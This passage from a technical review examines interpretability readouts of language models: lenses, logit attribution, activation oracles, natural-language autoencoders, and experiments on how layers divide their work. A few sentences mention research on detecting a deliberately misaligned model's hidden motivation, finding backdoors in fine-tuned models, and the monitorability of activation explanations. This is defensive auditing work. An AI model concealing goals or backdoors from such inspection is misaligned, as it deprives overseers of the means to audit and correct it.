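| What the probe reads | Colour of the object asked about | Size of the object asked about | Error in counting other objects |
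|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream at the best layer | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Tuned-lens scores for "yes" and "no" at every layer | 0.68 | 0.76 | 1.19 |
| Final logits, two tokens per model layer | 0.79 | 0.77 | 1.17 |
| Final logits for "yes" and "no" only | 0.14 | 0.55 | 1.78 |
| Baseline | 0.12 | 0.50 | 2.00 |

The residual stream contains much information about the whole scene. A tuned lens that tracks only the scores of "yes" and "no" retains much of it, as does a modest set of the final logits. Colour is a weak example because the question often mentions it. Size and the number of other objects are better examples, and Fedzechkina and colleagues report that these details don't in practice change the probability of answering "yes" or "no".

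By contrast, visual noise did change the answers, and its level could be partly recovered from the final logits for "yes" and "no" alone. Fedzechkina and colleagues call this recovery highly accurate, but they report a squared error of 0.77 for LLaVA-7B, compared with 1.00 for the baseline.

Defenders of lenses can reply that information with no role in a one-word answer may still be useful later, since a general-purpose model may next have to answer a question about the other objects. They can also reply that these probes were trained on labelled examples to combine dozens of scores. A person reading the top ten words would not see what the probes found, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary readouts are full of unused concepts. It still shows that finding a concept in an activation is weak evidence that the current answer depends on it.

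### Contributions that a later layer erases

Direct logit attribution credits each component with what it adds to a token's final score. This seems closer to measuring what the model uses than decoding a word does, but it can credit a component with an effect that never reaches the output.

Suppose a four-layer version of the toy model must name the country where the Louvre is. Layer 1 retrieves the city and writes (0, 3), which points towards "Paris". Layer 2 reads the city and writes (2, 0), which points towards "France". Layer 3 clears the city, which is no longer needed, by writing (0, −3). Layer 4 always adds (1, 0). The final state is (3, 0), so the answer is "France".

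The table compares each layer's attributed contribution with its actual effect, found by removing the layer's output and letting the later layers respond.

| Layer | Attributed to "France" | Attributed to "Paris" | Actual effect on "France" | Actual effect on "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The attribution for layer 1 is wrong about both words. Without layer 1, layer 2 would have no city to look up, so "France" would lose 2 points. The score of "Paris" wouldn't change, because layer 3 would have nothing to clear.

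*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Dao and colleagues, 2023) describes a real case in a four-layer transformer. Later attention heads removed what an earlier head had written, so attribution was misleading about the earlier head. Elhage and colleagues had seen only hints of such removal in the weights of trained models. A four-layer model can't show how often this happens in large models.

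The attribution scores still add up correctly, with layers 1 and 3 together giving the right total of zero for "Paris". But a researcher has to know that these two layers should be considered together. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend checking attribution scores against the effects of interventions, for instance by averaging the gap between them. In the toy model, the gap for layer 1 is 2 points for "France" and 3 for "Paris".

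Erasure also makes a lens harder to interpret. In this model, the logit lens ranks "Paris" first after layers 1 and 2, and "France" first after layer 3. Layer 2 needed "Paris" to find the answer, so the example gives no reason to dismiss "Paris" as noise, even though the change looks like the correction of a wrong guess on the refinement view. The example does support a narrower warning from Lincroft and colleagues that later layers may overwrite a top-ranked token, and that information the model relies on may never reach the top of the list.

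### Decoders that answer in sentences

A lens can return only a list of tokens. A language model used as a decoder can express much more, but its description may include its own knowledge of the world.

Patchscopes inserts an activation into a prompt for an existing model, without further training. The prompt might be "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?", with the activation replacing the one at the question mark. The model tends to continue the pattern, so its next word may reveal what the activation represents. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) instead trains a model to answer questions about another model's activations, such as what tone that other model's instructions call for.

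In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) extended this training to more kinds of question. They trained the oracle on about a million examples, including tasks in which it predicts the text before or after the point where the activation came from.

*Natural-language autoencoders* describe an activation without being asked a question about it. One language model, the verbaliser, turns an activation $h$ into a text $z$, and a second, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation $R(z)$. Training reduces the squared error $\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2$. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that their final autoencoders recovered 60% to 80% of the variance of the activations.

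### Testing whether the answer comes from the activation

Li and colleagues asked whether such descriptions contain *privileged information*, meaning information that someone could get by inspecting the model's internal states but not by prompting it. They tested Patchscopes and LIT on two models with about 8 billion parameters each, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct.

Earlier researchers had tested decoders on facts such as the currency of the United States. As a first control, Li and colleagues gave an ordinary copy of the model the same questions and the original input text, but no activations. On Llama, this copy averaged 64% over six kinds of fact, while LIT also scored 64% and Patchscopes 38%. On Ministral, the copy scored 68%, LIT 61% and Patchscopes 27%. A good score on this benchmark therefore doesn't require access to the target model's activations.

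The second control used a separate model, trained on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct the input text from activations. An ordinary Llama then answered from the reconstructed text. When the reconstruction used all the activations at layer 15, the answers averaged 64% over the six categories, about the same as LIT, though LIT did better on athletes' positions and sports. So a decoder could do well by recovering the input and answering from its own general knowledge, a shortcut known as *text inversion*.

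The third experiment used facts that the decoder couldn't already know. Li and colleagues invented people, each with a country, a favourite food, drink, sport, kind of music and board game, and trained the target model on their biographies. They made three versions of the data. In the first, the attributes matched what a person's name might suggest. In the second, they shuffled the attributes among the people, and in the third, they made up both the people and the attributes. The table averages the Llama results over the six attributes.

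| Facts taught to the target model | Text only, no activations | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes that fit the names | 15% | 23% | 33% |
| Shuffled attributes | 1% | 12% | 4% |
| Made-up people and attributes | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Most of the success disappeared when the names no longer hinted at the answers. Much of Patchscopes' remaining success came from sports and board games, where there are few plausible answers and the method gets many tries. When the target had learned the shuffled facts, the decoders' answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones. The decoders seem to have recovered the name and based their answers on it.

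Li and colleagues then taught made-up facts to the decoder as well. LIT averaged 24% when both models had learned the facts and 27% when only the decoder had, although the target then had no information about them. Each attribute had at most ten possible answers, so guessing could account for part of both scores. They conclude that these descriptions often reflect the decoder's knowledge more than the target's. They still consider the methods promising but want controlled tests of where the information comes from.

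The score of zero comes from a very demanding test, which required the decoder to produce made-up words it had never seen. The facts may also be hard to extract from the activations by any method. When both models had learned the made-up facts, a simple probe averaged only about 25%, no better than LIT.

Karvonen and colleagues replied with their own version of the shuffled test, using 100 invented people. The target model's input was only "My name is" and the person's name, and the oracle's training had included no activations from a model that had learned the facts. On open models, accuracy rose from about 5% for an untrained decoder to about 14% for the full oracle, and reached 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. Text inversion can't explain these gains, because the input contains nothing about the person's tastes.

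In another test, models gave hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. The oracle can therefore recover some privileged information. But on the open models, about 86% of its answers about the invented people were wrong, and Karvonen and colleagues warn that it often answers when its confidence is low. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) still lists text inversion as a reason oracles are hard to evaluate.

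### Explanations with invented details

Natural-language autoencoders have a built-in check, because a good explanation should let the reconstructor recover the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge, however, that this objective doesn't require the text to be readable or even related in meaning to the activation. They keep it readable by first training both models on summaries of the text that preceded each activation, which may also push the explanations towards describing the input.

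The objective also doesn't penalise false additions, as *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out. Two texts that lead to the same reconstruction receive the same score, even if one contains an invented detail. Researchers call such inventions *confabulation*. For instance, the explanation for a passage that mentions a historical dynasty may falsely add that the passage names a particular king. In an example from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an explanation attributed the quote "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that didn't contain those words.

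*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) measures how well the explanations capture the gist and the details of an activation. A language model used the explanations to pick out a true account of an activation from rival accounts. It picked the true account in all 320 comparisons (drawn from 40 conversations) with accounts of other activations, but in only 56% to 64% of comparisons with fluent rivals that contained one, two or four false claims. Guessing would give 50%. An explanation can therefore reliably distinguish its activation from others and still be a poor guide to whether a particular claim is true.

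Chen (2026) found in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that the usual training makes explanations more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also adds more unsupported details. Chen proposes training the verbaliser on the whole range of activations compatible with an explanation, and reports that this keeps the gain while slowing the growth of confabulation.

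In reply, the inventors advise reading explanations for their themes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims repeated at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. Anthropic also reports a test in which an automated investigator had to find the hidden motivation of a deliberately misaligned model. It succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the explanations and less than 3% of the time with other tools. This is good evidence that the explanations help an investigator form hypotheses, but it doesn't validate individual sentences. Claims about the model's reasoning are also harder to check than claims about what the input text contains.

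### Checks for a published readout

Barez and colleagues recommend fixing the scope, success criteria and baselines before applying a method, and reporting its failures along with its successes. Combined with the controls above, this gives a set of questions that a reader can ask about any published readout:

1. Did the researchers choose the target words, layers and positions before looking? If they searched for them, did they run the same search on the controls?
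2. How often does the word appear for random vectors, and for similar prompts that don't involve the concept?
3. Do the results cover every prompt tested, or only selected examples?
4. Could a model that sees only the input text give the same answer?
5. Does the decoder still give the answer when the target model doesn't know it? Can it report facts that only the target has learned?
6. If the readout is a sentence, does the evidence support each claim in it over a plausible false alternative?
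7. Does changing the decoded direction alter the output as predicted, and by more than an equally large change in a random direction?

The last question matters most when someone claims that the model uses a concept. The earlier checks can be enough to support the weaker claim that an activation contains the concept.

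## Do layers refine one estimate or do different jobs?

The refinement view implies that neighbouring layers are roughly interchangeable, so deleting one should reduce accuracy only slightly, and swapping two of them should hardly matter. If layers do different jobs, the model should depend on particular layers, and a layer that relies on another's output should fail without it. Tests on trained models have contradicted the simplest version of each prediction.

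### Early guesses are mostly common words

The charts in *interpreting GPT* showed plausible early guesses but covered very little text. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) counted such guesses on a much larger scale. They applied the published tuned lenses for GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B to Wikipedia passages cut off at random points. At each layer, they recorded the top token and how common it is in Wikipedia.

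In Pythia's first layer, the top token was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time. The same ten tokens make up only about a third of the model's final predictions. To measure how many guesses survive, Gupta and colleagues use the *flip rate*, the share of positions where a layer's top token differs from the model's final choice:

$$\mathrm{flip}_\ell = \Pr\big[\arg\max_v q_\ell(v) \neq \arg\max_v p(v)\big],$$

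where $q_\ell$ is the readout at layer $\ell$ and $p$ is the final distribution. When Pythia's first-layer guess was one of the ten most common tokens, it had changed by the end almost 80% of the time. Guesses from outside the thousand most common tokens nearly always changed. Overall, Gupta and colleagues estimate that later layers replace 60% to 80% of early guesses, and they call the process "guess-then-refine".

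A high flip rate shows that the early guesses are poor, but it doesn't show that they came from the model rather than the lens. A lens that ignored the activation and always returned the same distribution would minimise its average KL divergence from the final output by returning the average final distribution, so its top token would always be the same common word. If that word were "the", and the model's final choice were "the" 8% of the time, the flip rate would be 92%. A flip rate of 80% would be better than this default, but a lens might achieve that using only the current token. An early guess is a draft only to the extent that it does better than such defaults.

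Gupta and colleagues argue that guessing common words is the best strategy for a layer that has processed little context, and that the model learns this strategy during pretraining. But pretraining optimizes only the final output, whereas the tuned lens is trained to make sensible guesses at every layer.

Gupta and colleagues tested whether the lens was responsible for the common words among the top guesses in early layers. Averaged over many passages, the lens gave each token about the same probability at early layers as the final layer did, so it was not inflating common words on average. However, a lens that ignored the activation and always output those average probabilities would pass this test perfectly. In a better test, they retrained Pythia's lens with the contribution of "the" to the loss cut by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most frequent top guess in the early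 layers. This makes it less likely that the amount of training on "the" explains the result, although the lens may have raised "the" along with similar words such as "a". With the plain logit lens, the top guesses in early layers were mostly rare tokens, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to the logit lens failing there.

The same problem affects their finding that easy words settle early. Determiners such as "the" first became the top prediction at around layer 5 in Pythia and Llama 3 8B, while nouns, verbs and adjectives took until nearly layer 20. A lens that outputs common words by default will be right early whenever the answer is a common word. Their results on facts are harder to explain this way. For correct answers of three tokens, such as "New York City", the first token became the top prediction at around layer 27 of Pythia's 32, the second at around layer 20, and the third,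 which is easy to predict once the first two are in the text, at around layer 12.

Their most useful experiment doesn't rely on a lens. They took the activation at the answer position of a sentiment question, where the answer is "positive" or "negative", and inserted it at the same layer while the model answered a multiple-choice question with options A to D. The model still answered with a letter when they inserted the activation at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they inserted it at a late one. The switch came at roughly the depth where the tuned lens first ranked all the valid options at the top, except in Llama 3 8B.

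So the later layers can still choose the right kind of answer if they receive the wrong activation early enough. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model first collects the valid options and then chooses between them. Choosing between options is a kind of refinement, but collecting them and choosing between them are also different jobs.

### Deleting and swapping layers

Belrose and colleagues repeated the ResNet deletion experiments on a transformer, which they believed no one had done before. Only the first layer was crucial, and removing any other barely raised perplexity. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, extended the test to four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, using a million tokens from the Pile. They deleted each layer in turn, leaving the residual stream unchanged at that point, and also swapped each pair of adjacent layers.

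Models with a layer deleted or two layers swapped kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy without retraining, and models with more layers were more robust. But deleting or moving the first layer made predictions nearly uninformative, and swapping the last two layers had the same effect in Pythia, though not in GPT-2. In the middle of the network, swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one.

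Simple algebra shows what a harmless swap means. If $f$ and $g$ are the updates that two neighbouring layers compute, the state $h$ becomes

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{normal order:}\quad & h + f(h) + g\big(h+f(h)\big),\\
\text{swapped:}\quad & h + g(h) + f\big(h+g(h)\big),\\
\text{first layer deleted:}\quad & h + g(h).
\end{aligned}$$

The first two lines are equal if neither layer responds to what the other writes. This can be true of two layers with unrelated jobs, such as recording the country and recording the tense of the verb, or of two layers that make the same kind of correction. A harmless swap therefore shows that the order doesn't matter much, which is compatible with either view.

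The damage from deleting a layer depends partly on how later layers respond. This limits what deletion can show, even though it looks more informative because losing the layer that records the country should remove the country. Suppose the correct value of some quantity is 8, and each of two layers closes half of the remaining gap. The first adds 4 and the second adds 2, for a total of 6. Without the first layer, the second has a gap of 8 to halve and adds 4, so the total falls by only 2 even though the deleted layer had contributed 4. Now suppose instead that the first layer writes 8, and the second is a backup that writes 8 only if no value is there. Deleting the first layer then leaves the result unchanged.

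Small damage is therefore evidence of a small contribution only if later layers carry on as before. Researchers have found that later layers often compensate for the damage, which is called *self-repair*. Lad and colleagues count self-repair as support for iterative inference, because a layer that corrects errors will correct more when there are more to correct. But a backup that takes over when another component is damaged would also produce self-repair, without refining anything.

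Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, made larger changes. They skipped layers, reordered them, and ran them in parallel, so that no layer in the group received the others' output. The first and last layers again differed from the rest, while the middle layers were surprisingly uniform, and on some kinds of problem the models tolerated all three changes. However, repeating a single middle layer severely damaged performance, according to the summary of this work in *Is One Layer Enough?*. This counts against the refinement view for the same reason as the trouble with repeated ResNet blocks. The middle layers seem to share a common format but carry out different procedures.

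### Four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues proposed that language models work in four stages, with blurred boundaries:

| Stage | Proposed job | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenisation | Combine the tokens of a word or name | Early attention favours the previous five tokens, and the first layer is indispensable |
| Feature engineering | Build up facts and context | Probes improve quickly, but logit-lens readouts hardly approach the output |
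| Prediction ensembling | Turn features into candidate next tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens appear from about the midpoint |
| Residual sharpening | Remove leftovers and adjust confidence | Neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them |

One study sorted neurons by their effect on each token's score, much as Geva and colleagues had done for MLP vectors. A prediction neuron strongly raises the scores of a few tokens, and a suppression neuron strongly lowers the scores of a few. Prediction neurons were most common about 85% of the way through the layers.

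To test whether such neurons work as a group, Lad and colleagues trained probes to predict from neuron activity whether the next token would be "-ing". Probes on several neurons did better than probes on any single one, and sometimes better than the model's top prediction. This fits their idea that the model combines next-token predictions from many components, which would explain why removing one layer in the upper half does little harm. But the probe result shows only that the neurons carry complementary information.

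This scheme divides the work between groups of layers and allows refinement within each group. The evidence for the second stage comes partly from the logit lens, which may fail to decode the lower layers. Lad and colleagues acknowledge that averaging over a million tokens can produce smooth stages even if individual tokens follow quite different paths.

### Whether late layers build anything new

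A layer can matter by improving the current prediction or by producing something that further computation needs. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tried to separate these roles. Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Amino Acids*, describe the method, which they borrowed for models of proteins:

1. Choose a random position in the text.
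2. Skip one layer at every position up to that point, but run it as usual afterwards.
3. Measure how much the outputs of later layers change at the positions after that point.

Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had much less effect than skipping one in the first half, and the effect dropped sharply around the middle. Csordás and colleagues concluded that many later layers only refine the final probabilities. They called this wasteful, because most practical uses depend only on the few most probable tokens. They also found that harder problems did not shift the computation into deeper layers. One would expect such a shift if the model used extra layers for extra steps.

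Some of the decline is built into the test. No later position receives the last layer's output, so its score must be zero, and layers near the top have few layers above them to influence. But the architecture would produce a gradual decline, not a sharp drop halfway. A more serious limitation is that the test measures only effects on later positions, so a late layer could be essential to the current answer and still score close to zero. In the J-lens readouts of Claude Opus 4.5 doing a three-step calculation, the intermediate results ranked first only in the last third of the network. That is one prompt and one lens, but it is a reason to doubt that late layers only adjust probabilities.

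The result need not contradict Belrose and colleagues' finding that a model's predictions take more layers to settle on prompts it learned late in training, because the two studies measure different things. On a hard prompt, an answer may become the top choice at a later layer because the evidence for it is weak, even if every layer does the same work as on an easy prompt.

Siji and colleagues found a similar drop in most of the seven protein-model families they tested. Some of these models predict the next token and others fill in masked tokens, so next-token prediction can't be the only cause. In one family, ESM3, the earliest layers had the least effect.

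### Neighbouring layers that partly cancel

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that successive layers' updates often point in partly opposite directions, whereas refinement suggests similar or unrelated directions. They took each layer's update to be the vector its attention and MLP together add to the residual stream, and measured its cosine similarity with the next layer's update over about 100,000 tokens.

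In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the average cosine between the updates of neighbouring layers was about −0.2, and in some cases it reached −0.4. The pattern was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers. Updates from layers further apart were mostly unrelated or reinforced each other. In a stream of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine of two random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.016, so −0.2 is far outside the range expected by chance. The effect is still partial, because a cosine of −0.2 between updates of equal length means that the second cancels a fifth of the first.

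The other two families, GPT-2 and Phi, showed no such pattern. Much of the evidence for interchangeable layers comes from GPT-2, so it may be a poor guide to newer models.

Models learn the cancellation during training. Untrained models lack it. In OLMo 7B, it was missing after 5% of training, began to appear at 21%, and grew stronger after that. It occurs more often at numbers, dates and line breaks than at ordinary words such as "sustainability", and more often late in a long text. These are the places where a token's meaning depends most on its context.

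To check that the next layer really responds to the previous one, Patrawala and colleagues rescaled the previous layer's update $a$ before the next layer read it:

$$h + (1+\alpha)\,a, \qquad -1 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

At $\alpha = 1$, which doubles the update, the next layer opposed it more strongly. The opposition weakened almost in proportion as $\alpha$ fell. At $\alpha = -1$, which removes the update, the next layer's output in the earlier part of the network pointed partly in the direction of the missing update. This kind of compensation complicates deletion experiments. Patrawala and colleagues caution that removing an update puts the model in a state it never normally encounters, and that self-repair and ordinary cancellation may be separate mechanisms.

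They then asked whether the next layer shrinks the whole update or only parts of it. They linearised the layer and found directions in which it responds to a change of size 1 by adding a change of size $\lambda$ along the same direction, for a net change of $1+\lambda$. Among the directions that mattered most in the previous update, $\lambda$ clustered near −1, where the layer cancels the change, and near 0.5, where it amplifies it. For neighbouring layers without the cancellation pattern, $\lambda$ clustered near zero.

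The proposed explanation is that one layer adds several candidate features and the next, with more context, removes those that don't fit. At "202" in "1,808,202", for example, one layer might add "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove two of them. Patrawala and colleagues did not test this explanation or identify what the reversed directions mean.

If a layer routinely adds information that the next layer removes, it is not improving the estimate in every direction at every step, although a defender of refinement could call the removal error correction. Someone who sees the stream as a shared channel could call it clearing space, but information removed so quickly can have been useful to only one later layer. Under either interpretation, a lens readout may contain words that the next layer will delete.

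### Evidence from chess, tables and diffusion

In chess, researchers can check whether successive layers play better or only get closer to the network's final choice. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, adapted the logit lens to Leela Chess Zero, a 15-layer transformer that treats each square of the board as a token. Leela normalises the residual stream itself after each addition, so their lens zeroes the later layers' outputs but keeps the normalisation steps. They then had the decoded layers play against each other.

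Leela's playing strength rose with depth, but unevenly. Its Elo rating went from 351 at the input to 993 after the sixth layer, barely changed for the next several layers, and then climbed from 1,117 after the twelfth layer to 2,268 at the output. The ranking of moves had almost no correlation with the final ranking until the last few layers, while the spread of probability stayed about the same throughout. Probability shifted from captures to checks to quieter moves instead of concentrating on one move. The layers do improve on each other, but not by gradually refining an early estimate of the final move.

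In thousands of puzzles, a middle layer of the chess network Leela gave the winning move, but the output gave a different one. In 63.4% of these puzzles, the winning move was not lost until the final MLP. Most of the puzzles involved a sacrifice, which the network replaced with a safer move. Sandmann and colleagues recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions by changing activations to put less weight on safety. The training objective doesn't explain why the network drops these moves, because the search that generates Leela's training targets gave the correct move 93.1% of its weight on average.

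Late layers therefore seem to have a separate job of adding a preference for safe play. This might still count as refinement on average, since the last layer raises playing strength by about 600 Elo points and these puzzles are unusual positions. The causal tests also come from a single network.

*Is One Layer Enough?* gives more direct evidence for refinement from tabular models, which predict a label for a row of data from labelled example rows. A one-layer model, trained to apply its layer repeatedly, performed about as well as a six-layer model while using only 20% as many parameters. So at least for these tasks, six different sets of weights aren't necessary. But the ordinary tabular models were more sensitive to swapped layers than language models are, which suggests that their layers had specialised.

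Masked diffusion models write text by filling in hidden tokens over many passes. In *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue that refinement also happens across the layers within each pass. In LLaDA-8B-Instruct, the average cosine similarity between the states before and after a layer was 0.93. But high similarity is easy to get in a residual stream, where even an update that adds something entirely new, at right angles to the state and 40% as long, gives 0.93.

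Their deletion results are more informative. The full model got 70% of maths problems right. Its accuracy fell to an average of 60.9% when they removed one layer, 48.8% when they removed two consecutive layers and 28.8% when they removed four. Removing the first four layers reduced it to zero. The steady decline suggests that many layers contribute, though the test used only ten problems.

### Looped transformers

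Looped transformers reuse the same layers, so one might expect them to refine one estimate. Wang and Reid (2026) studied two such models in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*. Ouro-2.6B runs a stack of 48 layers four times, and its training rewards a good prediction at the end of every loop. Huginn-0125 repeats a block of four layers, 16 times in this study, and receives the encoded input again at each repetition. Its training rewards only the final output. Wang and Reid compared both models with Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary model with 64 layers.

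Ouro refines its estimate from loop to loop. The KL divergence between the logit-lens readout and the final output was 1.7 nats after the first loop, 0.5 after the second and 0.1 after the third. By the third loop, the top token matched the final one 92% of the time. Harder questions took more loops. "Paris" was the top answer to an easy question about the Eiffel Tower after one loop. When the model was asked for the currency of the boot-shaped country, the intermediate answer "Italy" appeared in the second loop. The answer to 47 + 38 settled only in the fourth.

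On eight test prompts, the logit lens's top token matched the next token of the model's reply at 64% to 71% of positions at the ends of loops, but at only 1% to 7% in the middle of a loop. The figure for Qwen never exceeded 9% between layers 8 and 40. In this respect, an ordinary model resembles the inside of one Ouro loop rather than a series of loops. Predictions are readable at the ends of Ouro's loops because it was trained to produce them there.

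The J-lens was initially misleading about Ouro. When fitted to the final output, it showed only punctuation in the first three loops, but lenses fitted to the end of each loop showed "Italy" from the second loop on. Wang and Reid could not carry "Italy" from one loop to the next with any of their averaged linear maps, even though the concept was present in both loops. Their explanation is that each loop converts its results into something close to a prediction, and the next loop computes the concept again.

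Huginn showed no steady progress toward the answer. The logit lens matched the next token at 15% to 25% of positions throughout the repeated block, with little change over depth, then rose to 63% at the very end. The J-lens could read an intermediate answer from the second or third repetition onwards. When Wang and Reid cut off the repeated input halfway through, that answer fell from a median rank of 11 to 2,749 within one repetition, and soon to chance. Huginn was recomputing the answer from the input each time rather than improving a stored estimate.

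Reused weights can also carry out a sequence of different steps. Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, trained small looped models to follow chains of relations between made-up entities, with feedback only on the last entity. In one design, the logit lens at the answer position showed the first entity in the chain, then the second, and so on, with perfect accuracy even on chains longer than those in training. Each entity is a separate step in the chain rather than a rough estimate of the final answer. The models also had little ability to correct errors, so a mistake at one step carried over into the next. In a looped model, then, each pass may improve an estimate, as in Ouro, or take the next step in a calculation.

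### A result that would decide the question

Most of these experiments alter a layer and measure the damage. The damage can be small because the layer makes a minor correction, because it does an unrelated job, or because another layer compensates for the change. A better test would be to give the later layers a specific wrong value and see what they do with it.

Suppose a model is naming the capital of the country that makes champagne, and a researcher changes a middle-layer activation from "France" to "Italy". If later layers refine an estimate using the prompt, they should restore "France" and the answer should stay "Paris". If they carry out the next step on whatever they receive, the answer should become "Rome". To show refinement, the researcher would have to see the state move back towards "France", because the model might still answer "Paris" if it had looked up the capital before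 the change. Swapping the layers that restored "France" for their neighbours would then show whether any nearby layer can do the same.

The refinement view would have strong support if large ordinary models usually restored the original value after it was replaced, at many depths and on prompts that were not hand-picked. If they usually computed from the replacement instead, the division of labour would be hard to deny. Liang and colleagues ran a similar test on their small looped models. They replaced the entity at the answer position with one from another example, and the next step started from the replacement.

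## Do all layers write in the same coordinates?

To replace "France" with "Italy" in a middle layer, a researcher has to know which direction represents "Italy" at that layer. The logit lens takes its directions from the unembedding matrix, which the model applies only after the last layer. These directions work for a middle layer only if that layer writes concepts in the same coordinates as the last layer.

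*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), a paper on finding backdoors in fine-tuned models, points out that only the top of the network has to match the unembedding matrix.

### Why the assumption roughly holds near the output

Residual connections limit how much the coordinates usually change in one step. Write $F_k$ for everything layer $k$ adds to the stream, and $F'_k$ for the matrix of its derivatives. A small change to the state passes through layer $k$ unaltered, and the layer's response to it is added on top. Leaving aside effects that travel through other positions, the derivative of the final state is therefore a product with one factor per remaining layer:

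$$\frac{\partial h_L}{\partial h_\ell} = (I + F'_L)(I + F'_{L-1})\cdots(I + F'_{\ell+1}).$$

The logit lens replaces this whole product with the identity matrix $I$. If each factor is close to the identity, a product of two or three will be close to it too, but a product of thirty may not be.

Suppose each layer rotates a concept's direction by 3 degrees, which changes the vector by only about 5% of its length. The cosine between the original direction and the rotated one is 0.99 after three layers, 0.87 after ten, and zero after thirty. A logit lens applied thirty layers below the output would therefore not detect the concept.

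Gurnee and colleagues found a similar trend in Claude Sonnet 4.5 when they compared the directions that the J-lens and the logit lens assign to each token. The average cosine between the two directions was near zero in the first third of the network, rose to about 0.7 by layer 58 (on their scale from 0 to 100), and approached 1 in the final few layers.

The partial agreement in the middle layers also needs explaining, since those layers could use any consistent set of directions. In the commentaries by Dehaene and colleagues, Nanda guesses at two reasons. First, in some contexts the model outputs "basketball" as the very next word, so if a middle layer uses one direction for basketball everywhere, keeping it near the output direction would help in those contexts. Second, many components have to use the same direction, and training on different prompts shifts it in different ways. Most of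 these shifts would cancel out, while those towards the output direction would add up.

### Drift, outlier dimensions and growing norms

Belrose and colleagues looked for changes in coordinates in Pythia 12B by comparing the covariance matrices of different layers. A covariance matrix records the directions in which a layer's activations vary, and by how much. For two layers with covariance matrices $C_1$ and $C_2$, they computed

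$$\frac{\langle C_1, C_2\rangle_F}{\lVert C_1\rVert_F\,\lVert C_2\rVert_F},$$

where the numerator multiplies the matrices entry by entry and adds up the results. The score is 1 when the matrices are the same apart from overall size.

The similarity between the covariances of two layers' hidden states fell steadily as the number of layers between them grew, a pattern called *representational drift*. The covariance often changed sharply at the last layer. This is a particular problem for the logit lens, which decodes every layer with the last layer's matrix.

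The drift was hard to see because of *outlier dimensions*, a few coordinates with far more variance than the rest. Two of them appeared at layer 4 of Pythia 12B and dominated the comparison until Belrose and colleagues removed them. Outliers can also dominate a readout, because normalisation divides the activation by its overall size. Two very large values shrink all the others, so the ranking depends mainly on how the unembedding matrix treats those two coordinates. The logit lens decodes the outliers as content even if a later layer would have changed them before the final decoding.

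The residual stream vector also tends to grow longer with depth, as layers keep adding to it. Normalisation keeps this from affecting the ranking of tokens, but it hides how little an early state may contribute to the final one. If the vector has length 20 at layer 10 and length 200 at the end, the logit lens scales the early state up as though it were the whole final sum, so a word that looks certain in the readout may hardly affect the output.

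The coordinates drift gradually enough that neighbouring layers nearly share them. A tuned-lens map trained for one layer usually worked on nearby layers with a modest loss of accuracy. The loss was greater between layers with less similar covariances (a rank correlation of −0.78 between similarity and loss). It was also greater when a map trained on a layer with the outliers was applied to a layer without them than in the reverse case.

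An affine map can thus correct much of the mismatch, but this is fairly weak evidence that the layers share coordinates. Other researchers have used affine maps to join the bottom of one network to the top of another, independently trained network, with little loss.

### GPT-Neo and BLOOM

The logit lens's failures on these models look different from each other. On GPT-Neo the readouts were useless, so nostalgebraist's modified version kept the last layer $F_L$ and decoded

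$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell + F_L(h_\ell))\big).$$

This helped only partly, though it should have solved the problem if the last layer alone converted the stream to output coordinates. The conversion may begin in earlier layers, or the last layer may not work properly on states it never normally receives.

BLOOM's readouts were legible, but many only repeated the input token, which could mislead a reader into thinking that the model had not yet begun to predict anything. In the 560-million-parameter version, the tuned lens extracted much better predictions from the same activations, whether or not Belrose and colleagues kept the last layer. The starting vector apparently still lay in directions that the unembedding matrix picks up, while what the model had computed since then lay in other directions.

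### "France" in different coordinates

A small change to the toy model shows how a change of coordinates can mislead. The unembedding rows are still "France" (1, 0), "Paris" (0, 1) and "the" (−1, −1). Layer 1 again works out that the country is France, but now stores this as (0, 2) instead of (2, 0). Layer 2 adds $Ah + b$, where

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

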